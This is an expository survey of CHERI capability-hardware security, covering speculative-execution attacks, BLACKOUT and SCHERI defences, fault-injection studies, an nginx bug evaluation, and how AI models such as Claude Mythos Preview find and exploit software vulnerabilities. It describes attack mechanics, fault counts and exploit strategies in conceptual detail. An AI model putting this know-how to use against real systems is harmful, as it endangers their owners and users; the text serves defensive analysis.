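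CHERI's designers considered transient-execution attacks in a 2018 report by Watson, Woodruff and colleagues, soon after the first such attacks became public. According to the summary by Henes, Muench and colleagues in *Transient-execution attacks on the CHERI Morello platform*, the designers expected bounds to hold during speculation as long as every speculative access went through the capability checks. They worried mainly that processors might also guess the contents of capabilities, including their bounds and permissions.

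### Two goals for a defence

Song, Bognar and colleagues (2026), in *SCHERI*, separate two goals that are easy to confuse.

Sandboxing requires that untrusted code cannot speculatively read memory outside its sandbox. Suppose a malicious image decoder runs in a browser compartment with no capability to the saved passwords. It can try to cause a misprediction that makes the processor read them speculatively. The processor can prevent this by not fetching memory that the decoder has no capability to access.

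The other goal is to stop trusted code from leaking secrets that it is allowed to read. An encryption library, for example, has to read its key. The library may be written in constant time, so that the key never affects an address in normal execution. But a misprediction can send the processor into another part of the library while the key is still in a register, and the code there may use that register as an address. Sandboxing the library doesn't prevent this, because the library still needs access to the key.

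### Forged capabilities on CHERI-Toooba

Most of the evidence on sandboxing comes from CHERI-Toooba, a research processor that runs on reprogrammable chips. It executes instructions out of order, and can work on up to 64 at once and complete two per clock cycle.

The processor it grew out of, RiscyOO, was tested earlier in *Developing a Test Suite for Transient-Execution Attacks on RISC-V and CHERI-RISC-V* (Fuchs, Woodruff and colleagues, 2021). Four Spectre attacks worked on the ordinary version. On the CHERI version, suitable bounds stopped Spectre-PHT, but the other three still worked. Two variants of Meltdown, a related attack that uses data from a read the processor should have refused, failed on both versions, so their failure can't be attributed to CHERI.

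*Safe Speculation for CHERI* (Fuchs, Woodruff and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack that exists only because of CHERI. The CHERI-Toooba processor could pass a new capability to later instructions before it had finished checking that the capability granted no more access than the one it came from. A program could therefore briefly use a forged capability to read memory. The processor then raised an exception and undid the read, but a trace of it stayed in the cache.

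A working exploit for Meltdown-CF ("capability forgery") ran as an ordinary process under CheriBSD and read secret data. The forged capability never reached the program's architectural state, so CHERI's guarantee still held for completed instructions.

CHERI had allowed a processor to respond to an illegal change to a capability either by raising an exception or by clearing the capability's tag. An exception takes effect late, and the illegal capability may be usable until then, whereas clearing the tag makes it useless from the start. As a fix, the CHERI architecture and the drafts of the RISC-V standard now adopt the researchers' recommendation to clear the tag.

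CHERI-Toooba had a second weakness in how it predicted jumps. Its prediction tables stored whole capabilities, so a wrong prediction supplied both an address and the right to run code there, even if that code lay outside the current compartment. Capabilities to code usually permit reading data too, so a mispredicted jump can also leak data.

### The Capability Speculation Contract

Fuchs and colleagues propose a rule for every CHERI processor, which they call the Capability Speculation Contract. Whenever a processor issues an instruction fetch or a data access during speculation, some capability has to permit it. That capability must be either:

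1. in the committed register file; or
2. in memory that the capabilities in (1) can reach, directly or through other capabilities.

The "committed register file" means the register values from instructions that are certain to complete, including those that haven't finished yet. An access counts as "issued" even if the processor finds the data in an internal queue and never goes to the cache.

Suppose a compartment's only data capability covers a 64-byte record, and the record contains one pointer, to 32 bytes of text. Even during speculative execution, the processor may read only those 96 bytes of data. It may briefly hold a forged capability to other memory, but it must detect the forgery before using that capability to access memory. Illegal data therefore never enters the processor core, so the designers don't have to identify every side channel through which it might leak.

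The test for this rule clears the caches, gives a program access to a single word of memory, loads that word, and then runs random capability instructions. A cache miss during those instructions means the processor tried to read memory that the program had no right to access. This method reproduced every known violation involving data accesses in CHERI-Toooba.

Full enforcement on CHERI-Toooba increased clock cycles by 3.43% on the standard SPECint2006 benchmarks. The researchers describe their implementation as simplistic and expect that better designs could reduce the overhead. They compare their result with a 10.7% overhead on Morello, which enforces part of the contract, apparently by accident. The two processors are very different, so the figures are weak evidence of which design is better. They also don't establish the overhead of full enforcement on a large commercial processor, which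 speculates much further ahead than CHERI-Toooba does.

The contract allows speculative reads of everything a compartment can reach, including data its code would never normally read. For example, a benign text-formatting library would never follow a chain of pointers from a request to the server's private key, but the processor may do so after a misprediction without breaking the contract. The advice to pass a compartment as little as possible therefore applies to speculation too.

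### Morello

Henes and colleagues adapted existing attacks on Apple's Arm-based processors to Morello and ran them under CheriBSD. They describe their results as preliminary.

| Attack | What the processor gets wrong | CHERI version of RiscyOO | Morello |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre-PHT | Which way a branch goes | Stopped by suitable bounds | Stopped by suitable bounds |
| Spectre-BTB | Where a jump through a pointer leads | Worked | Worked |
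| Spectre-RSB | Where a function returns to | Worked | Suspected but not tested |
| Spectre-STL | Whether a read depends on an earlier write | Worked | Not tested |
| Two Meltdown variants | Whether to use data from a forbidden read | Failed | Not tested |

In the first version of the Spectre-PHT test, the secret lay within the pointer's bounds, and the attack recovered it even in pure-capability code. When the researchers narrowed the bounds to exclude the secret, the attack failed and the secret no longer showed up in the cache. They can't tell whether the processor blocked the read or performed it without leaving a visible trace.

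Developers have another reason to set tight bounds, because a speculative read can reach any memory within the pointer's bounds. That includes neighbouring fields in default builds and usually the whole process in hybrid code.

The researchers also tried to misuse capabilities during speculation. Widening a pointer's bounds didn't expose any data outside the original bounds. Narrowing them did take effect, so the attack recovered only data within the narrower bounds. Attempts to use invalid capabilities also failed. Therefore, nothing like Meltdown-CF has appeared on Morello so far.

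One unusual case did leak a secret. The program set a pointer only if a condition was true, then read through it. During the attack the condition was false, so the pointer should have stayed empty. The processor predicted that the condition was true, speculatively set the pointer and read the secret through it. A program therefore can't rely on an ordinary "if" to withhold a pointer during speculative execution.

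Spectre-BTB worked in both hybrid and pure-capability code. Henes and colleagues infer that Morello, like the RISC-V design, stores whole capabilities in its table of predicted jumps, and they suspect the attack on predicted returns would work for the same reason. Tight bounds help little here because the attacker sends the processor to code that already has a suitable pointer.

New protections don't necessarily cover speculative execution either. Gülmez and colleagues exclude transient-execution attacks from the threat model for FRESCO, their design for disabling pointers to dead stack frames. FRESCO checks that a pointer is still valid before a read completes, so a program cannot use the result of a read through an invalid pointer, but the read might still leave a trace in the cache.

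### BLACKOUT and blinded capabilities

BLACKOUT, an extension to CHERI, aims to stop trusted code from leaking its own secrets. It uses a spare bit in each capability to mark the data the capability points to as secret, or "blinded".

When a program loads data through a blinded capability, the processor marks the destination register, and the mark spreads to anything computed from that data. If the program uses a marked value as a memory address or a branch condition, the processor raises a fault. During speculation, the processor blocks the leak without raising a fault.

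Under BLACKOUT, the login service in the earlier example would fault as soon as it used its secret number to choose a table entry. The fault makes an otherwise silent leak visible, which is useful in testing, but the developer would still have to rewrite the code to read all 16 entries.

*BLACKOUT Data Oblivious Computation with Blinded Capabilities* (Nyman and Gulmez, 2025) describes an attacker who can run a spy program at the same time as the victim. It aims to stop leaks through the cache, instructions whose speed depends on their inputs, and contention for the processor's execution units. Its threat model also includes all variants of Spectre within one address space. The operating system must be trustworthy because it switches between programs and cleans up after them.

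The stack is difficult for BLACKOUT because it holds secret and public data side by side. BLACKOUT forbids a blinded and an ordinary capability from covering the same memory, but the ordinary stack pointer covers the whole stack, including any secret local variables. BLACKOUT makes an exception for the stack pointer and relies on the compiler to access those variables only through blinded capabilities.

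BLACKOUT needs another exception for registers saved to the stack. When a function runs out of registers, the compiler saves some there, and a saved secret would normally lose its mark. BLACKOUT therefore stores the eight-byte secret next to an eight-byte marker and sets the tag for that block of memory. When the program loads all 16 bytes again, the processor detects the marker and restores the secret's mark.

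### How a secret loses its mark

Song and colleagues found five ways in which the processor could read a secret from the stack without marking it, and demonstrated two of them on the BLACKOUT prototype:

| Weakness | Why the mark is missing | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Partial read of a saved register | The processor reads only the eight-byte secret and never looks at the marker | Demonstrated |
| Damaged marker | A wrong guess makes the marker or tag appear changed | Needs a form of speculation that the prototype lacks |
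| Read through the stack pointer | The stack pointer covers secret variables but isn't blinded | Demonstrated |
| Leftover data | The processor reads an old secret before the program overwrites it | Probably exploitable with more work |
| New pointer derived from the stack pointer | The new pointer isn't blinded either | Probably exploitable with more work |

Both demonstrations rely on the processor mispredicting where a function returns. The victim puts a secret on the stack and calls another function. The attacker has manipulated the processor's predictions, so when that function finishes, the processor briefly continues in the wrong place. The code there reads the secret in a way the compiler would never have allowed, then uses it as an address. The processor allows the access with this unmarked value, which leaves a trace in the cache.

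BLACKOUT protects the stack only if instructions run in the order the compiler planned, and speculation breaks that order. The Capability Speculation Contract wouldn't help, because the victim's own stack pointer authorises the speculative reads.

The researchers also reported an error in BLACKOUT's hardware and another in its compiler, which didn't mark structure fields properly. They told the developers about all the problems before submitting the paper. BLACKOUT is a research prototype, so the attacks put no users at risk.

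### SCHERI reverses the default

SCHERI, Song and colleagues' proposed alternative, treats everything on the stack as secret unless it is marked as public. A public value has a special marker and a set tag, a combination that only the processor can create because software can't set tags.

A missing marker is therefore much less dangerous in SCHERI than in BLACKOUT. In SCHERI, the processor treats a public value as secret and loses some speed, whereas in BLACKOUT it treats a secret as public and may leak it.

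SCHERI also keeps two marks for each capability, one recording whether the data it points to is secret and the other whether the capability itself is secret. For instance, the stack pointer's address is public, but the data it points to is secret by default. When a program saves a capability to memory, the processor stores the second mark with it. Otherwise, every pointer reloaded from the stack would count as secret, and the processor would have to wait before using it.

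When an instruction uses a secret as an address, SCHERI delays it until the processor confirms that it should run, rather than raising a fault. In the paper's example of an attack that reads a secret through the stack pointer, the stack pointer holds address 42. If the secret is 100, the attacker wants the processor to access address 142 and leave a trace there. SCHERI allows the first read, which fetches the secret, but marks the result. The second read needs the marked value for its address, so it waits. The processor then detects the misprediction and discards both instructions before the second accesses the cache.

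### What the proof covers

Song and colleagues prove that SCHERI doesn't add leaks to constant-time programs. They call the property relative speculative constant time.

Take two starting states, S and S′, with the same public data but possibly different secrets. Let C and C′ be the same two states on a processor that speculates, with the same predictions and cache contents and no instructions in progress. The theorem is:

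(S ≃pub S′ and S ≡ISA S′) ⇒ C ≡HW C′

The first condition means that S and S′ agree on all public data. The second means that an attacker would observe the same things in both cases if the processor ran one instruction at a time. These observations include the addresses the program accesses, the branches it takes and any values it writes to public memory. If both conditions hold, the attacker also observes the same things when the processor speculates.

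SCHERI preserves constant-time behaviour, but programmers still have to write constant-time code. Suppose an encryption program's key is either 5 or 9. If the program accesses the same addresses and takes the same branches with both keys, speculation on SCHERI won't help an attacker tell them apart. The theorem doesn't apply if the program reads table entry 5 with one key and entry 9 with the other, because the addresses then depend on the key.

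The theorem covers any method of predicting branches and any order in which the processor runs the waiting instructions, so it doesn't depend on a particular attack. But it also rests on several assumptions:

- All secrets have the correct marks at the start.
- Secret and public memory don't overlap.
- No memory is both writable and executable, which excludes programs that modify their own code.
- The attacker doesn't measure power use or electromagnetic signals, or cause hardware faults.

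The proof applies to a mathematical model with a small, simplified instruction set. The model leaves out sealed capabilities, so it doesn't cover sentries or the compartment switches that depend on them. A real processor could also contain design errors absent from the model, as CHERI-Toooba's early use of unchecked capabilities shows.

Nobody seems to have published a hardware version of SCHERI or any performance results. It will probably use some extra memory, because a public value on the stack needs room for its marker. Song and colleagues leave that to future work. The slowdown would depend on how often a program uses secret values in instructions that have to wait. Good constant-time code should rarely do this, but ordinary code that keeps unmarked public data on the stack might do it often.

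### Faults in the hardware

In all these attacks, the processor works as built. An attacker can also make it malfunction, for example with a laser or a brief drop in voltage. CHERI's specification does not cover physical attacks, and Arm designed Morello's security to defend against software attacks.

Eva Sophia Schreyer's 2026 master's thesis, *CHERI under Fault Injection*, tests what injected faults could do to pure-capability programs. Schreyer modified an emulator of a CHERI-RISC-V machine to simulate two kinds of fault. One flips a bit in memory, and the bit stays wrong until something overwrites it. The other makes the processor skip the capability check in a store instruction but still perform the store.

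The simulated faults hit the tag, the compressed bounds, the check itself or the bitmap that records freed memory. In most tests, the fault only removes CHERI's protection, and the attacker then exploits an ordinary software bug such as a buffer overflow. The attacker knows the program's source code, memory layout and bugs, and can hit the right bit at the right time.

| Attack | Fewest faults | What the faults hit |
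|---|---|---|
| Make a forged pointer usable | 1 | Tag |
| Write past the end of a buffer | 1 | Bounds |
| Change a variable that controls access | 1 | Bounds |
| Redirect a function's return, using plain data | 2 | Bounds and tag |
| Redirect a function's return, using a genuine code pointer | 1 | Bounds |
| Redirect a function's return by skipping checks | 1, 11 or 81 | Checks before stores |
| Keep using freed memory after revocation | 1 | Revocation bitmap |

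A single flipped bit can greatly change a capability's bounds because they are stored in compressed form. In one test, a flipped bit widened the bounds of a 16-byte buffer to 3,600 bytes. The function's return address began 96 bytes from the start of the buffer, so an overflow could reach it.

An attacker who skips checks can need many more faults, because each store outside the buffer requires a separate one. If the return address is d bytes from the start of a buffer of b bytes, and each store writes g bytes, the attacker needs (d − b)/g + 1 faults. With d = 96 and b = 16, that is 11 faults when the program writes eight bytes at a time and 81 when it writes single bytes. If the return address comes directly after the buffer, one fault is enough.

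The attack on revocation changes the bitmap that records freed memory and leaves pointers untouched. After the program frees an object, the attacker clears that object's record, so the next sweep leaves the old pointer valid but still lets the allocator reuse the memory. In the test, the old pointer and a pointer to a new object both worked at the same address, which revocation is supposed to prevent.

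One existing data-oriented attack, on the file server ProFTPD, failed. The attack has to overwrite several arrays and pointers. On 64-bit CHERI, two of the arrays alone would take up 1,056 bytes, but the overflow could write at most 1,023. The pointers would fit on a 32-bit version, but the attacker would have to restore at least eight tags, and each would require another fault. CHERI still makes complicated attacks harder even if the attacker can break some of its checks.

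### How realistic the faults are

The thesis reports whether each attack can succeed and how many perfectly placed faults it needs, but not how often a real attempt would work. The emulator always flips exactly the intended bit, while a real pulse may miss or change several neighbouring bits. Some of those changes would narrow the bounds instead of widening them. The emulator also doesn't model error-correcting memory, which many real systems have and which can repair a single flipped bit before software reads it.

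The single-fault redirection with a genuine code pointer is particularly optimistic because the test program obtained the pointer by taking the address of its own function. A real attacker would have to find a suitable pointer in memory and copy it over the return address without losing its tag. That generally requires control of another capability, which the attacker may not have. The table that links a program to its libraries is one possible source of code pointers, but the thesis doesn't demonstrate a complete attack using it.

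The access an attacker needs depends on the method. A laser can hit small areas of a chip with very precise timing, but the attacker first has to remove the chip's protective packaging. An electromagnetic pulse works with the packaging in place, but it is less precise and the probe has to be close to the chip. To disturb the voltage or the clock, the attacker needs access to the power supply or clock signal. These methods are a realistic concern for cars, smart devices and other equipment that an attacker can take away or open, but much less so for a server in a locked data centre.

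Software can cause some faults remotely. Rowhammer flips bits by repeatedly accessing nearby rows of memory, and CLKSCREW misuses a processor's power-management controls. Both are usually less precise than a laser, and Schreyer tested neither against CHERI. Accidental bit flips are fairly common. The thesis cites a Mozilla engineer's estimate that about 25,000 of 470,000 crash reports in one week might have involved a bit flip. But an attacker needs a particular bit to flip at a useful moment, so crash reports don't show how likely an attack is to succeed.

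Error-correcting memory for tags and the revocation bitmap would block the simplest attacks. A processor could also store a cryptographic code with each capability and check it before use, which would detect changes to the bounds or permissions. To protect against skipped checks, the program would need a separate bounds check before the store, so that the attacker had to cause two well-timed faults instead of one. Running the same store twice doesn't help, because the first one has already written the data.

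## What an automated attacker can do with what remains

Injecting a hardware fault usually requires physical access to the machine, but a search for software bugs can run unattended on a copy of the code. During 2026, AI systems became good at both finding and exploiting software bugs. How much this helps an attacker against a CHERI machine depends on which bugs the hardware's checks don't stop and whether AI systems can find them.

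### Fourteen planted bugs

The vulnerabilities planted in nginx for DARPA's contest are a fair test of CHERI in the sense that, as Davis points out, nobody chose them to suit the hardware. The contest's organisers didn't know about CHERI, and CHERI's developers didn't know about the contest's version of nginx. One of the 14 released bugs recreates a real vulnerability from 2009, and the organisers invented the rest.

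roundofthree ported and analysed the software alone, and Robert Watson, one of CHERI's main designers, reviewed the write-up. For each bug, roundofthree started nginx with the settings that the bug needed, sent the contest's official input and checked whether a worker process had crashed, and why.

| Bugs | Type | Result on a Morello board |
|---|---|---|
| CPV1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 14 | Access outside an object | Bounds fault |
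| CPV15 | Overflow within a structure | Fault only with a longer input or sub-object bounds |
| CPV5, 13 | Null pointer | Crash |
| CPV10, 17 | Double free | No fault in CheriBSD 24.05; the allocator stops the program since 25.03 |
| CPV9 | Use after free | No capability fault, but a crash through a null pointer |
| CPV11 | Use after free | No fault; nginx discloses the host's details |
| CPV12 | Overflow in Linux-only code | Not tested |

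roundofthree counts the first three rows, nine bugs in all, as trapped. But a conventional processor also crashes on a null pointer, and Davis notes that on Morello the ordinary page fault takes priority over the tag fault in such cases. That leaves seven bugs where CHERI's own checks made the difference, out of 13 that roundofthree could test.

CPV12 is a bug in a feature that can send part of a file in reverse order. The contest's developers wrote the feature for Linux only, and roundofthree left it out for fear of adding new bugs while porting it. The bug comes from a fixed-size buffer, so CHERI would probably have stopped it.

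CHERI also caught two bugs that the organisers had not meant to plant. One is the missing space for the Prefer header. The contest's bug detector, AddressSanitizer, stopped the program at an earlier double free, so the program never reached this overflow, whereas CheriBSD 24.05 let it continue past the double free. The other appeared when roundofthree sent a harmless request with an ordinary email address in its From header. nginx reserved a buffer exactly as long as the address, then wrote a terminating zero one byte past the end. roundofthree has since found that an attacker could use at least one of the two bugs to take control of the program.

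The study is much less informative about bugs that don't corrupt memory. Every planted bug came with an input that triggers an AddressSanitizer error. AddressSanitizer doesn't detect missing permission checks, so the set contains no bugs of that kind. The closest is CPV11, which discloses information that only a remote administrator should see, but it does so through freed memory.

An attacker who only wants to crash nginx can still do so with most of these bugs, and many of the contest's bug descriptions list denial of service as the harm.

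### What AI systems can find and exploit

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model it considered too good at hacking for general release. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple method for finding bugs with the model. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test its guesses and wrote a report. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain bugs.

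A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old bug that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The crash comes from a write through a null pointer, so CHERI would presumably not have prevented it.

The bigger change was in exploitation. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned bugs in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment. From a list of 100 known Linux vulnerabilities, it picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two, three or sometimes four bugs to gain full control of Linux. But after several thousand scans,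 it had not exploited any of the remotely triggerable memory bugs it had found in Linux. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to Linux's layered defences.

Other groups have found similar results. In *ExploitGym*, an academic benchmark, models are given a description of a real vulnerability and must produce an exploit that runs code. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120, and both still had some success with common defences switched on. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

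Epoch AI is less sure that the model was much better than its predecessors at finding bugs. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, it found one minor vulnerability and reported four false ones. Earlier AI tools had scanned curl and may have found most of its bugs.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partner organisations used the model to find more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in their software within weeks. According to Epoch AI, more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities were published in June as in any month before the announcement. Some of the rise reflects spending, since Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

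Taking over a whole network is harder than exploiting one program. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. By late May, it had become the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. Several stronger models have come out since, so all these results understate what an attacker could use by the end of 2026.

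### Memory errors and the rest

Few of these results separate memory errors from other bugs, but Anthropic (2026) publishes a list that does. By 2 November, the company had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, and it had published details of 95 CVE records. Sorting those 95 by the bug class that Anthropic gives produces these totals:

| Class | Records |
|---|---|
| Access outside an object | 51 |
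| Use after free and double free | 15 |
| Integer errors | 2 |
| Certificates, signatures and weak cryptography | 9 |
| Injection of commands, queries or scripts | 6 |
| Authentication and authorization | 5 |
| Files, web requests and sandbox filters | 5 |
| Resource exhaustion | 2 |
| **Total** | **95** |

(The first row includes a stack overflow that Anthropic classes as "other".)

The last five classes account for 27 records, or 28%. Only five records (5%) are labelled as authentication or authorization bugs. But the non-memory bugs are often serious, and include four of the ten records rated critical.

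Fifteen of the 27 are in software such as web applications and cloud tools, written mainly in languages that already prevent most memory errors. The other 12 are in C or C++ programs, the kind of code CHERI is meant to protect. Seven of those are in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an exploit for one of the seven, CVE-2026-5194, that could forge certificates and make a fake banking website look genuine. The bug makes the library accept a certificate it should reject, without any invalid memory access, so recompiling the library for CHERI would not help.

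These proportions reflect how people searched more than how common each type of bug is. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because they are easier to confirm than logic bugs, which don't trigger a tool like AddressSanitizer. AddressSanitizer either reports a memory error or it doesn't, and all 112 of the bugs that an earlier model reported in Firefox turned out to be real.

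Anthropic's totals also need some caution. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found many discrepancies in the published data, though it considers the tools valuable. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the November update lowered three totals because many reported findings were duplicates. Four bugs in the list have two CVE records each.

FreeBSD is a more direct comparison, because CheriBSD is based on it. AI found six of the bugs in the eight security advisories that FreeBSD published in April 2026, according to Fort's *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*. Fort's company, AISLE, found three of the six with its own system. One of those three was in the program that requests a network address when a computer joins a network. The program copied text from the server's reply into a file without handling quotation marks properly, so a malicious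 server could add its own settings to the file and later run commands as the superuser. CHERI would not detect this, because the text stays within its buffer.

Most of the serious FreeBSD findings still involve memory. Calif's *An AI audit of FreeBSD* describes 15 kernel bugs and gives the causes of three. One is a stack overflow and another is an index beyond the end of a table. CheriBSD's kernel should stop both if the bounds are tight. The third is a use after free. That kernel has no revocation, so the use after free would still occur, but an attacker could not inject pointers into the reused memory as Calif's exploit does.

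In a fourth case, memory and design errors overlap. FreeBSD can link two storage servers so that one takes over if the other fails. The servers send each other kernel pointers without authentication. Calif's *The Taking of FreeBSD One Two Three* describes how anyone who can reach that connection can take control of the machine. FreeBSD documented the danger instead of redesigning the protocol. On CHERI, a pointer that arrives over a network has no tag, so the protocol would not work as it is. If developers replaced the pointers with numeric identifiers but left out authentication, the kernel would carry out an attacker's requests using its own valid pointers.

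Automated tools can find logic and authorization bugs, and Carlini and colleagues report several complete login bypasses. Nobody has published a figure for how quickly these tools find such bugs compared with memory errors in the same program.

### No AI agent has attacked CHERI in public

Nobody seems to have published a test of an AI agent against pure-capability software. The nginx bugs came from a contest for automated systems, but a person tested them on Morello.

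The closest thing to such a test involves CVE-2026-4747, a 17-year-old bug in FreeBSD's file-sharing server. Mythos Preview found it and wrote an exploit that gives anyone on the network full control of the machine. The server copies up to 400 bytes from a network message into a buffer that holds 96. The exploit uses the overflow to overwrite return addresses, so the kernel runs fragments of its own code in an order the attacker chooses.

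*CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* (Davis, 2026) reports that a Cambridge researcher reproduced the first step of the attack on CheriBSD. The processor raised a bounds fault and stopped the copy before the copy could corrupt anything. The kernel then shut down, so the attacker could still crash the server but not take it over. Even if the bounds had been too wide, the false return addresses would have had no tags.

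This is good evidence that CHERI stops an existing exploit, but the model had written that exploit for an ordinary machine. A proper test would give an agent a CheriBSD system, tell it how capabilities work and let it look for another way in.

Memory Integrity Enforcement, a protection in Apple's recent processors, offers a loose comparison. It attaches small tags to memory and pointers and checks that they match. Three researchers at Calif used Mythos Preview to find two macOS bugs and exploit them on this hardware. Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Helped Researchers Exploit Apple’s Flagship Security Feature* reports that they had a working exploit in less than a week. The attack starts from an ordinary user account and ends with full control. Apple's tags work differently from CHERI's and don't enforce bounds on individual pointers, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it does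 show that experts with an AI model can adapt quickly to a new hardware defence.

### When searching is cheap

Heelan argues in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that an organisation's ability to develop exploits will increasingly depend on how much computation it can pay for. An automated attacker would treat several of CHERI's remaining weaknesses differently from how a human expert would.

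Automation makes rare bugs worth looking for. Overflows within an object may be uncommon, but a model can read every structure in a program and check what follows each buffer. It can also check each of the 294 places where CheriBSD's kernel takes a capability to all physical memory when one page might be enough. A person would find this work tedious, and most of the results would be useless, but an attacker may need only one exploitable bug.

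When searching takes little effort, long attacks also become more practical. Carlini and colleagues warn that defences which rely on "friction rather than hard barriers" may become much weaker against AI models, which get through tedious steps quickly. They count address randomisation among the hard barriers, but this overstates its strength, since several of their own Linux exploits bypassed it.

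CHERI's tag is a hard barrier, because no amount of computation turns a number into a capability. An attacker who reuses valid capabilities mostly faces friction, and has to search for a suitable pointer, a way to copy it and a place where other code will use it. The attack that reached a private key from inside a CheriBSD compartment was already a simple automated search. The continuation that Gutstein sketched for an iOS kernel exploit would also take patience more than a new idea. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested Mythos Preview and were most concerned by its ability to do this sort of work, turning individual bugs into building blocks and then assembling complete attacks.

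The other likely response is to switch to bugs that the hardware doesn't prevent, such as errors in the rules for who may remove a virtual disk. An attacker with a memory bug on a conventional machine has little reason to study such rules, but on CHERI they may be the best place to start.

Such bugs are harder to confirm automatically because they don't cause a crash, the signal that has made automated bug-finding so reliable. An overflow that stays in bounds doesn't cause one either. But an attacker can often check for success in other ways. For example, if a program logs in without a password and then reads an administrator's file, the login bypass works. Subtler bugs, such as a user ID that is wrong only in certain circumstances, are harder to test this way.

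### A rough calculation

Some arithmetic shows how much the number of attempts matters. These are the author's own figures, not a published estimate.

Li and colleagues' sample of 439 kernel vulnerabilities contains 64 that break an access rule or some other rule of the system, and CHERI blocks none of them. Suppose that all 64 are useful to an attacker and that everything else is useless. A bug picked at random is then useful with probability p = 64/439, or about 14.6%. If an attacker finds n bugs independently, the chance that at least one is useful is:

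1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten bugs, the chance that at least one is useful is 79%. If an attack has three stages, each needing its own useful bug, the chance of completing all three is 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79, or about 50%.

| Bugs found per stage | At least one useful bug in a given stage | All three stages succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 55% | 16% |
| 10 | 79% | 50% |
| 20 | 96% | 88% |
| 30 | 99% | 97% |

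In this example, CHERI makes 85% of the bugs useless, so a three-stage attack almost never works with one bug per stage, but it almost always works with 30 bugs per stage.

The assumptions are crude and err in both directions. Many of the 64 bugs are minor or need privileges that the attacker doesn't have. If only a tenth of them were useful, an attacker with ten bugs per stage would complete the attack about once in 400 tries, and would need roughly 107 per stage to get back to even odds. Copies of the same model also tend to find the same bugs, so ten reports may contain only three or four different ones. The sample comes from reports about ordinary kernels, mostly Linux drivers, whereas a real chain might begin in a browser. An AI model also finds some types of bug more easily than others, so the bugs it finds won't be a random sample of past reports. Logic bugs have been among the harder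 types for it to find.

However, the calculation treats every remaining memory bug as useless to an attacker, including the 113 use-after-free bugs that CheriBSD's kernel does not block. Many attacks also need only one stage. For example, a single missing check in a file server may be enough to steal the files. The percentages are therefore not a forecast, but repeated attempts do improve an attacker's chances.

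### Ways in that leave memory alone

An attacker may not need a bug in the CHERI machine's own software. If a company gives an outside service access to its files, an attacker who controls that service can read those files over an ordinary connection, regardless of which processor the machine storing them uses.

An attacker can also get in through software suppliers. In October 2026, someone published a version of LiteLLM, a Python package, that contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. Fort's company reports that it detected the program three minutes after the release. A package like this runs with whatever rights its user gives it. Compartments could limit what it reaches, but bounds and tag checks would not detect it.

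Cryptography is a more basic dependency. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found mistakes in some of the most popular encryption libraries, which could let an attacker forge certificates or read encrypted messages.

Developers can correct mistakes like these without changing the algorithm. A weakness in the algorithm itself is worse, because it affects every correct implementation too. Researchers have found such weaknesses in MD5 and SHA-1, two hash functions that many digital signatures once relied on. If a device accepts software updates signed with an algorithm that an attacker can break, the attacker can sign a false update and the device will install it. If that update replaces the kernel, the attacker's code receives the root capabilities at the next boot. CHERI doesn't establish who wrote the code, so the hardware enforces whatever bounds the attacker's code chooses.

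### What CHERI still takes away

The CHERI Alliance's *AI has compressed the attack timeline* argues that CHERI "sharply limits what an automated attacker can achieve" even when a bug exists. The Alliance exists to promote CHERI, but for memory errors the evidence supports its claim. Most of the exploits that Mythos Preview's makers describe in detail rely on writing outside an object, reusing freed memory or putting a false pointer where the program will follow it.

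CHERI makes leaked addresses less useful to an attacker. Mythos Preview often needed one bug to find where the Linux kernel was in memory before it could use another to change something there. In one case it used a pointer that the kernel deliberately reveals to ordinary programs, so it didn't need a memory error for this step. On a pure-capability kernel, the attacker could not turn that address into a working pointer.

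Attacks on CHERI are also harder to reuse, because they depend heavily on what the vulnerable code can reach. AI reduces the work of adapting them to each program but doesn't eliminate it, so an attacker with a fixed budget will get through fewer targets.

Failed attempts can also reveal an attack. When CHERI stopped an overflow in nginx, the server's log recorded that a worker process had ended with signal 34, CheriBSD's code for a capability violation. Ordinary bugs can cause that signal too, but a sudden series of violations would be a good reason to investigate. An operator who collects the faulting instruction and the request that caused it might discover an unknown vulnerability from the first failed attack.

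A busy operator may never see this warning in the log, because nginx automatically replaces a crashed worker process. A careful attacker can practise on an emulator or a private copy of the system and attack the real one only once the exploit works. An attack that uses a missing permission check, or stays within a pointer's bounds, causes no fault. The warning is therefore most useful against attackers who make many attempts on a live system.

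### Automated patching

Defenders can use the same models to find bugs first, and patching, unlike CHERI, works on every type of bug. A two-line check would have fixed the Linux disk driver on any processor.

Repairs have lagged well behind discovery. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported, or about 12%. Anthropic wrote in May that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to report bugs more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Companies fix bugs much faster in code they own. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's Claude Security tool, customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own software.

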